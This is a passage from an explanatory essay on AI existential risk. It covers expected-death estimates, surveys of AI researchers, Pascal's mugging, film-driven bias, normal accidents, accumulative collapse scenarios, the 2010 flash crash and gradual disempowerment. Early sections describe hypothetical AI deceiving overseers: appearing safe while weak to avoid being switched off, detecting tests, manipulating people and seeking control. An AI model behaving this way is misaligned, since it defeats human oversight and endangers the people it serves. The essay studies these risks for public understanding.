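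The figure of 80 million deaths is an average. If the 1 percent estimate is right, there is a 1 percent chance that everybody dies and a 99 percent chance that nobody dies this way. The average helps in judging what a precaution is worth. One that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation.

Nick Bostrom considers this a huge underestimate, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. In a 2013 paper he supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people throughout. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^9 × 10^9 / 100, or 10^16 future people, and a 1 percent risk to them is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives. Many people doubt that we owe so much to people who may never exist. But that objection doesn't apply to the 80 million figure, which counts only people already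 alive.

### No second attempt

Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work against existential risks. Most safety engineering depends on it. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later aircraft were safer. Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so the precautions have to work the first time they are needed.

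If weaker AI systems fail in smaller ways first, people will probably learn something from those failures, but a weak system's good behavior might also mislead them. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* illustrates this with a spam filter that becomes intelligent and works out that killing everyone would end spam. The filter can't do this while it is weak, and it never will if people switch it off, so for now it does best to assure them that all is well.

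Taken too far, this reasoning would make both good and bad behavior count as evidence of danger. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing how a system behaves in situations that appear unmonitored, although a clever enough system might detect the test.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI takeover is a serious possibility because there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, as Butterick recounts in *Domination*. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as long as we let them. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas had no say in how humans turned out, while people train AI systems and can test them before release.

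Hinton also gave a more specific reason in several interviews in 2023 (*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* has the transcripts). Ten thousand copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share everything they learn, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics can't copy that knowledge into someone else's head. A system that had learned persuasion from everything people ever wrote might manipulate us as easily as a parent manipulates a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants peas or cauliflower and doesn't realize he could refuse both.

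If precautions have to work the first time, people need to start on them early. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether people would call it too soon to worry if they discovered an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. When to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the preparation takes. Russell thinks Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars is a poor comparison, because companies are already trying to build the dangerous technology. He compares their efforts to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

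Forecasts can also change faster than people can prepare. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he shortened this to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence", and added that nobody really knows, "which is why we should worry now". Fortune (2023) reported that he told journalists the danger was close enough to justify "putting a lot of resources" into finding out what to do about it. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he said that far more people were improving AI than trying to keep it under control, and asked where a newcomer could make the most difference.

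By 2026 some people thought the danger could come very soon. Paul Christiano, who had run safety research with Dario Amodei at OpenAI before leaving to found a nonprofit, responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation that September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is also worrying, because nobody could finish the plan after such a system arrived.

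### What AI researchers think

In May 2023 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that most AI researchers considered the idea of AI ending human civilization "baloney". Hinton replied that most people had once thought the Earth was flat. A survey that October provided data on what AI researchers thought.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those they contacted, 15 percent took part, or 2,778 researchers. Most of them also answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

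| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of all respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Domingos was wrong about his colleagues, since 58 percent gave such outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

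About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something like human extinction. About 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The researchers also worried about mundane risks. The survey asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. For manipulation of public opinion, 79 percent did, and for worsening inequality, 71 percent. An AI that causes a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly ranked only seventh. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario may be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. A researcher can consistently expect deepfakes to become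 widespread and see a 5 percent chance of extinction, and many researchers seem to hold views like these.

With a response rate of 15 percent, the answers may come disproportionately from people who worry about AI. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, shows how different a self-selected group can be. People who came to a public event at Harvard answered a version of the extinction question beforehand, and their median answer was about 50 percent. The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

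Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates of that risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Understanding the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

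Support among researchers for slowing AI seems to have grown since 2023. That year, 35 percent of those surveyed wanted AI progress over the next five years to be slower than it was then, and 38 percent wanted it faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These were different surveys, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

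### Numbers without data

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) thinks nobody should rely on such estimates, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a hundred years of flights, but no AI has ever wiped out a species. She argues that averaging many of these estimates still produces only a hunch.

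Plenty of evidence supports her view. In March 2023 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "somewhere between 1% and 100%". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as 10 to 20 percent, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50 percent, and Alexander gives it as anything from 10 to 50 percent. Some of this variation arises because people are estimating different things. Christiano's figure is usually given as 46 percent, but in the 2023 post it comes from, he gave that as the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

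The survey answers have problems of their own. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by advances in AI, so the true probability for the second question can't be higher than for the first. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events. And AI researchers aren't especially good at predicting AI. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

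The table below converts several estimates into expected deaths, assuming that everyone alive would die. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and the AI experts in the third row both took part in a 2022 forecasting exercise.

| Who | Chance | Of what | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI "doom", with no date | Under 800,000 |
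| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 | 30 million |
| AI experts (median) | 3% | Extinction by 2100 | 240 million |
| Surveyed researchers (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Up to 400 million |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | Everyone killed within ten years | Over 800 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so a government can't use the calculation to decide how much to spend. Still, spending nothing would be hard to justify unless the risk is far below even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 percent, which would mean 800,000 expected deaths.

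### Tiny chances of huge losses

A different objection is that reasoning from expected losses can justify almost anything. Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known versions, a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the chance that he will is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger promises more, until the reward multiplied by the chance is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal follows the arithmetic, he has to hand over the wallet. Almost everyone agrees that he shouldn't, but philosophers disagree about why.

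Bostrom's estimate of the number of future people implies that a tiny cut in extinction risk can outweigh a large and certain benefit. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which is better than saving 9,000 people for certain. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same precaution saves 0.008 lives in expectation, and nobody would bother with it. The argument for giving extreme risks priority is therefore much easier to defend when it leaves future generations out.

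A 1 percent chance also isn't tiny. An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about that high, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt an example of Pascal's mugging. That objection works well against someone who says AI deserves priority even if the risk is one in a trillion, but not against Hinton or Hubinger, who think the risk is large.

Butterick points out that people who want to build AI quickly can use the same arithmetic, because they expect benefits so great that slowing down would be immoral. Suppose a year's delay causes 5 million deaths, because new medicines arrive later, and reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The lower risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the delay is worthwhile. If the delay reduces the risk by only 0.05 points, it saves 4 million lives and isn't worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on how much a delay would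 reduce the risk, as well as on the size of the possible catastrophe.

### Does anyone know what would help?

It is very hard to find out how much a research program reduces an extreme risk. If a $1 billion program cut the risk of human extinction from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which would be a bargain. But nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could check how much they had reduced the bias of the hospital program.

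Well-meant work can also backfire. Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behavior, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for a mass audience, and its success started a race among competitors. It is hard to say whether the method has made the world safer on balance.

Hinton said in 2023 that he had no solution and wasn't sure there was one. A majority of researchers in the survey said the problem of AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want was very important or among the most important in the field, and a majority thought it was harder than other problems. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

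Proponents can answer by choosing measures that would be useful under many different assumptions. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. It asks for this because no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has a way to do it together. The statement doesn't ask for a pause. If the danger turns out to be small, the tools will have cost some money, but governments won't have to use them.

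Hinton thinks a takeover might in one respect be easier to prevent than mundane harms, because no government wants to lose control to an AI. A government may, however, want to use AI to manipulate an election abroad or to fight with robot soldiers, which gives it a reason to resist rules against those uses. He therefore thinks the United States and China might agree to work against a takeover, as rivals have sometimes agreed about nuclear weapons. Both would first have to believe in the danger, and each would have to trust the other not to cheat.

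### Is it evidence that a danger resembles a film?

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people not to learn about the future from films long before critics used the films against them. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good story. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 about "generalization from fictional evidence". He pointed out that a screenwriter made up the events of *The Terminator* to suit the plot, yet when someone mentions the film in a discussion of AI, everyone starts thinking from it, even those who reject it.

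These are good reasons to distrust vivid details, but not to think the underlying event is unlikely. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent, and a takeover would have a 1 percent chance of involving humanoid soldiers. The film's version then has a probability of 0.05 percent and is rightly called far-fetched, but the chance of a takeover is still 5 percent.

Butterick makes a similar point with his "Skynet fallacy". Filmmakers design a fictional AI to be interesting to watch, he says, so it is inherently unlikely, and a real one would hardly build humanoid soldiers when other methods take fewer resources. He finds HAL much more believable. HAL can't move around, so it has to work through the ship's systems and the astronauts, whose trust it has to keep.

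Films have depicted real dangers before. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear power plant, opened in March 1979, twelve days before the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The film didn't make the accident any more likely, but anyone who had dismissed the danger because it was in a film would have been wrong.

The bias Bostrom described can also make people too optimistic. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Such a film would have no heroes and no battle, so hardly anyone would make it. In *The Terminator* people fight back, and an audience may think a war against machines would be a fair fight.

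The resemblance of extreme AI risks to film plots would matter more if people feared AI only because of films. Fiction has had some influence. When Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, he referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872. But influence has also gone the other way. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In any case, people can check an argument, such as Russell's calculation about the coffee robot, without knowing what inspired it.

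Safety writers, like their critics, often reject the Terminator as a picture of AI risk. The Conversation's guide says the real risks "in no way resemble" him, because he has strength and armor but lacks the extreme intelligence that people should fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Sam Altman's view that a dangerous AI probably wouldn't care about us either way, and would wipe us out while trying to do something else. Hinton accepts Zador and LeCun's point about evolution, but he worries that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to seek control anyway.

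Butterick goes further and doubts that the machine would need to be clever. He expects one that can dominate people to be "brutally stupid" and to care about us no more than a tornado cares about the houses it destroys. None of these writers believes in the film's villain, so showing that the villain is absurd doesn't refute them. They think a machine could cause a catastrophe without malice, a possibility that people who dismiss the story usually reject along with the villain.

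### "Existentially serious"

Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss mundane risks because extinction would be worse. Hinton came close to this in a CNN interview in May 2023. The interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out while he worked there. He replied that their concerns were rather different from his and weren't as "existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

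Meredith Whittaker told Fast Company that she found this "stunning", given who suffers most from AI today. She heard it as a man with millions of dollars saying "Those aren't existential to me". Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had also forced out, complained to Fortune (2023) that Hinton was skipping over the harms to marginalized people "to worry about something farther off".

Hinton was right by Ord's definition of existential risk, since biased software doesn't threaten to end humanity. Whittaker was using "existential" as Kamala Harris did later that year, for anything that threatens a person's own existence. But Hinton had been asked about Gebru, a colleague who had lost her job, and ranking risks was a poor answer to that question. He also remarked that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving Google, though Gebru had voiced hers while she still worked there.

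Hinton was more careful in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. He listed fake news, polarization and lost jobs among the risks, and also mentioned bias and discrimination. He said he wanted to talk about an AI takeover because many other people were already talking about the rest. There is nothing wrong with this division of labor as long as somebody works on the other risks.

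Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a much clearer example of the reverse dismissal. It mentions the world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl disaster, and says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst such catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected. But if the Second World War counts for so little on this scale, wrongly denying someone a place in a hospital program counts for nothing.

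The expected-loss argument doesn't require anyone to think like this. It compares actions, so a cheap repair that is certain to help people can be worth making even if a larger danger exists. To justify refusing it, someone would have to show that it took money or people away from work on the larger danger. Those who call extreme risks a distraction carry the same burden. Bostrom's comparison of disasters to ripples also assumes that they don't lead to larger ones, but the First World War helped to cause the Second, which led to the atomic bomb.

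## How small failures could add up to a collapse

Some researchers think that a long series of ordinary AI problems, such as errors, security breaches and lost jobs, could cause civilization to collapse without any AI trying to take over. If they are right, mundane risks could themselves lead to existential catastrophe, and it makes little sense to tell people to worry about mundane risks instead of existential ones.

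### Normal accidents

The idea that small faults can combine into a disaster is older than modern AI. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge reading also made them think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated.

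The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident that year, and in 1984 he published *Normal Accidents*, a book in which he blamed such failures on complexity and tight coupling. The American health research agency AHRQ calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, once a process starts, it must finish within a certain time, so a failure can spread before anyone steps in. AHRQ considers many health care organizations complex, but only hospitals tightly coupled. If a clinic's booking system breaks, it can see its patients the next day, but a surgeon can't postpone the rest of an operation that has already begun.

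Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. Two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected, and the failure spreads through the rest of the system. Adding warnings and safeguards doesn't always help, because they are extra parts that can also fail and interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow prefers to divide systems into modules, so that one can fail without affecting the others. He thinks people should consider abandoning a system that can't be divided and could cause a catastrophe.

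AI could make other systems more complex and more tightly coupled. Suppose a bank's model relies on a credit agency's model, which relies on a third company's data. Nobody at the bank may be able to trace an error, and automated decisions leave little time to look for it.

Perrow did not think that every famous disaster was a normal accident. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear accident within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. But he blamed bad management for Chernobyl, Fukushima and the chemical leak at Bhopal, and thought complexity and coupling only made these accidents worse. Fukushima's operator admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Before the financial crisis of 2008, firms ignored years of warnings because they were making so much money. These disasters were preventable, but they give little reason to expect that people will repair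 the weaknesses they know about.

### Boring apocalypses

Research on existential risk has concentrated on single events that could kill everyone, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, considered this too narrow. They adapted a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

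The hazard is the outside source of danger, and vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes them more likely to fail. Liu and colleagues describe the hazard as the thing that kills people and the vulnerability as the way they come to die from it. Exposure measures how far the hazard can reach that weakness. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings are weak.

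Because the formula multiplies its terms, a small hazard can do as much damage as a large one if the society it strikes is fragile enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that a hazard able to kill everyone would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but that such a catastrophe could also happen without one. They accept that something still has to set off the collapse, and that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable, would be so powerful that resilience would hardly matter.

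They sort vulnerabilities by how we come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as needing food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of an alternative food supply for the years of cold after a huge volcanic eruption. Others come from carelessness, such as security flaws in computer chips that nearly everyone uses. People keep some on purpose. Intelligence services may stay quiet about flaws in infrastructure software because they hope to use them against a rival.

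AI can change several of these factors at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might help a government catch someone engineering a plague. The same system could help a dictatorship find its opponents, or reveal where another country hides its nuclear weapons, weakening deterrence between the two countries. Less spectacular effects, such as unemployment and automated propaganda, could leave people too distrustful to cooperate against other dangers, including climate change. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also looks for indirect routes of this kind, and deliberately does not assume that anyone will build artificial general intelligence.

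Liu and colleagues hope that ordinary improvements in government might protect humanity from extinction. But they warn that a solution can create new weaknesses, as Perrow said of safeguards.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh has worked out the idea in most detail for AI. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- **The decisive hypothesis:** existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
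- **The accumulative hypothesis:** existential risk from AI results from many smaller disruptions that build up over time and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Toby Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, so his usage leaves out the accumulative route. Kasirzadeh compares that route to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She thinks the two kinds of catastrophe would start, spread and develop differently, and would need different kinds of oversight:

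| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local trouble |
| Spread | Into almost every system, rapidly | Through particular clusters, such as finance or the media |
| Course | Accelerates in one direction | Disruptions reinforce one another, with partial recoveries |
| Oversight | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Separate monitors for each sector, which share their data |

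Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked mirrors and refrigerators and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

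Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and the financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they read or hear. AI errors that once seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

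This scenario doesn't require an AI that wants power, so Zador and LeCun's argument that machines lack ambition doesn't address it. People would also find it harder to recognize when to intervene than they might with a rogue superintelligence, because no single step looks like the one to prevent. Kasirzadeh says a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but her example of a trigger is a coordinated attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy one. She also doesn't explain in detail why the survivors could never rebuild.

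The hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, beyond which a small push causes a sudden change, as when a glass shatters under increasing pressure. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where these thresholds lie, but suggests that researchers could estimate them from risk assessments, past trends, expert agreement and continual monitoring. Until someone does, it is hard to know what would count against the hypothesis, because it fits both a decade of AI failures and a quiet decade in which society slowly becomes more fragile.

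Critics may point out that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilization was as interconnected as ours, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021.

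The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She considers the complexity an advantage because it gives researchers a reason to look for links between sectors and early signs of instability. She wants them to test the hypothesis with computer simulations, and sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. However, a hypothesis can reflect the world's complexity well and still describe something very unlikely.

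Other researchers have taken up the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, sorts risks to society as a whole into decisive and accumulative ones and counts mass unemployment as accumulative. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm could contribute to the end of civilization. A flaw in software that controls power grids plausibly could, but a biased hiring program would have to do so very indirectly, perhaps by adding to distrust of institutions. So her argument raises the importance of some harms on the critics' lists more than others.

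### Two illustrations

A simple calculation can help to explain why a threshold might exist. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m², and so on. The expected total, including the first, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1:

| Further failures caused by each one (m) | Expected total |
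|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | No limit |

In reality a country would run out of things that could fail, and some cascades would stop early by luck even at m = 1. But the danger grows much faster as m approaches 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. A society could therefore become more fragile for years before anyone saw much difference.

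Repair works in the same way. If each failing company endangers ten others, and each of those has a 9 percent chance of failing, then each failure causes an average of 0.9 more, so m is 0.9. If emergency help saves half of the companies that would have failed, m falls to 0.45 and the expected total number of failures falls from 10 to about 1.8.

Failures can also happen together without causing one another. Imagine 50 hospitals, each with its own AI system and a 1 percent chance that the system fails in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 fail in the same year is 0.01^50, or 1 in 10^100. If all 50 instead rely on one model with a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaw disables every hospital that uses it, the chance that they all fail is 1 percent.

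The expected number of failures is half a hospital a year in both cases, so an administrator who looked only at the average would see no difference. The shared model would even seem safer in most years, because the chance that at least one hospital fails during the year is only 1 percent, compared with about 39 percent for separate systems. But when the shared model fails, all 50 hospitals fail at once, leaving none to take patients as the other 49 could after a single failure.

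*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this a common-mode failure and distinguishes it from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. Cutting the links between hospitals would help against propagation but not against a flaw they all share. For that, they would need different software or a way to work without any.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a common-mode failure, though AI did not cause it. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most organizations recovered within days.

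### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is a better test of the cascade argument, because one automated system's behavior did affect the next. That afternoon, when bad news from Europe had already unsettled markets, an asset manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post about the regulators' findings, puts their value at $4.1 billion.

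A computer program handled the sale and, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts, then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program following a 9 percent rule sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

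FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that outstanding orders to buy E-Mini futures fell from about $6 billion to $58 million. The trouble spread to ordinary shares because traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many automated traders then shut down. Some shares sold for as little as a penny, because the only remaining offers to buy were at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected to pay.

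At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave people time to enter new orders. The price began to recover, even though the asset manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m., and exchanges later canceled the most absurd trades. The Dow had fallen nearly 1,000 points, but MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that it closed only 348 points down.

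CME Group disputed the importance of the original sale, which it said accounted for less than 5 percent of selling in the worst three and a half minutes. If CME is right, the market's fragility mattered more than the size of the shock, as Liu and colleagues would expect. The crash also differed from Perrow's definition of a normal accident, in which everyone is trying to play safe. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the crash by placing fake orders. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing fake orders, though experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

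The crash supports Kasirzadeh's claim that trouble can pass between connected automated systems faster than people can respond. But it is also a case of successful repair. The five-second pause loosened the coupling, much as Perrow would recommend. CNNMoney (2010) reported that by June regulators had approved a rule to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five minutes.

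The market had advantages that other systems may lack. The exchange had installed its safeguard beforehand, and it worked. Investors outside the cascade still had money and a rough idea of what the companies were worth, so they could return as soon as they had time to think. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by canceling trades, which isn't possible when a failure at a hospital kills someone. After a widespread blackout, engineers may need days to restart the grid, and they need working telephones and fuel to do it.

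### From disruption to extinction

The main objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that societies notice small failures and repair them, and that even a terrible disruption is a long way from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki take AI catastrophe seriously but agree with much of this. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, they trace how a disaster could happen and which barriers would have to fail first. They insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole route. Worldwide disruption doesn't imply that civilization will collapse, and a collapse doesn't imply that everyone will die.

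They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They then separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it leads to one of these. If C is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once it has happened, the existential risk from such catastrophes is:

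C × (1 − Q)

Suppose C is 10 percent. If Q is 95 percent, the existential risk is 0.5 percent. If Q is 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent, ten times as high, although the catastrophe is no more likely. A complete estimate would also have to include outcomes that don't require a catastrophe, such as a slow loss of human influence while everything keeps working. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these numbers.

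There is plenty of evidence that institutions can learn. Sienicki and Sienicki mention aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance, which all developed standards and procedures for managing danger. But they point out that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI's capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control it. Competition between companies can make this worse.

For small AI failures to end in an existential catastrophe of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, at least four things would probably have to be true:

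1. Failures cause new failures faster than people can repair them.
2. The failures damage the means of repair, such as electricity, communications and trust in public instructions.
3. The backups fail too, and no unaffected region can provide enough help.
4. The survivors never regain the ability to rebuild, or nobody survives.

The first condition held briefly in the flash crash. For civilization to collapse, it would have to hold for much longer, which is more plausible if the second condition also holds. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can slow repair crews, which prolongs the failure. A country might still have its engineers, equipment and knowledge but be unable to get them to the right place. They cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, who found that two networks that depend on each other can be more fragile together than either would be alone. That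 study used mathematical models, so it shows how a cascade could happen, but not that a real country's networks would behave that way.

Shared AI models matter most for the third condition. Three emergency systems that depend on the same model, or the same telephone network, may all fail together. Governments and companies can reduce this risk now by using different suppliers and by keeping and practicing manual procedures. These precautions would be useful even if AI never came close to ending civilization, because they also limit the harm from ordinary blackouts and software failures.

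The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, and Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh can answer that a collapse today would be global and leave no unaffected region to help, and Liu and colleagues make a similar point about once-separate civilizations that have now merged. But global connections also help people recover, as when scientists in several countries produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year. For the condition to be met, billions of people would have to die or lose the ability to cooperate, and the survivors would have to be permanently unable to rebuild, even with books and tools still scattered around the world.

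Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will. A convincing account of permanent collapse has to explain what keeps the survivors from rebuilding. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the most plausible obstacles are the wars and engineered pathogens, rather than the deepfakes or lost jobs. Small failures might make a war or plague more likely and leave people less able to stop it, but the war or plague would probably cause most of the deaths.

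## How people could lose control gradually, without any accident

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society collapses after too many failures. Other researchers think people could lose control of the future even if almost everything went well. AI products would work as advertised, the power would stay on, and most people would get richer for a while. But human decisions would matter a little less every year, until people could no longer change where things were heading.

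Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way of getting it back. A bad government that voters can remove doesn't qualify, but a world of healthy, prosperous people whose votes and orders no longer change anything might. By Ord's definition, such a world could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

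### Getting what you can measure

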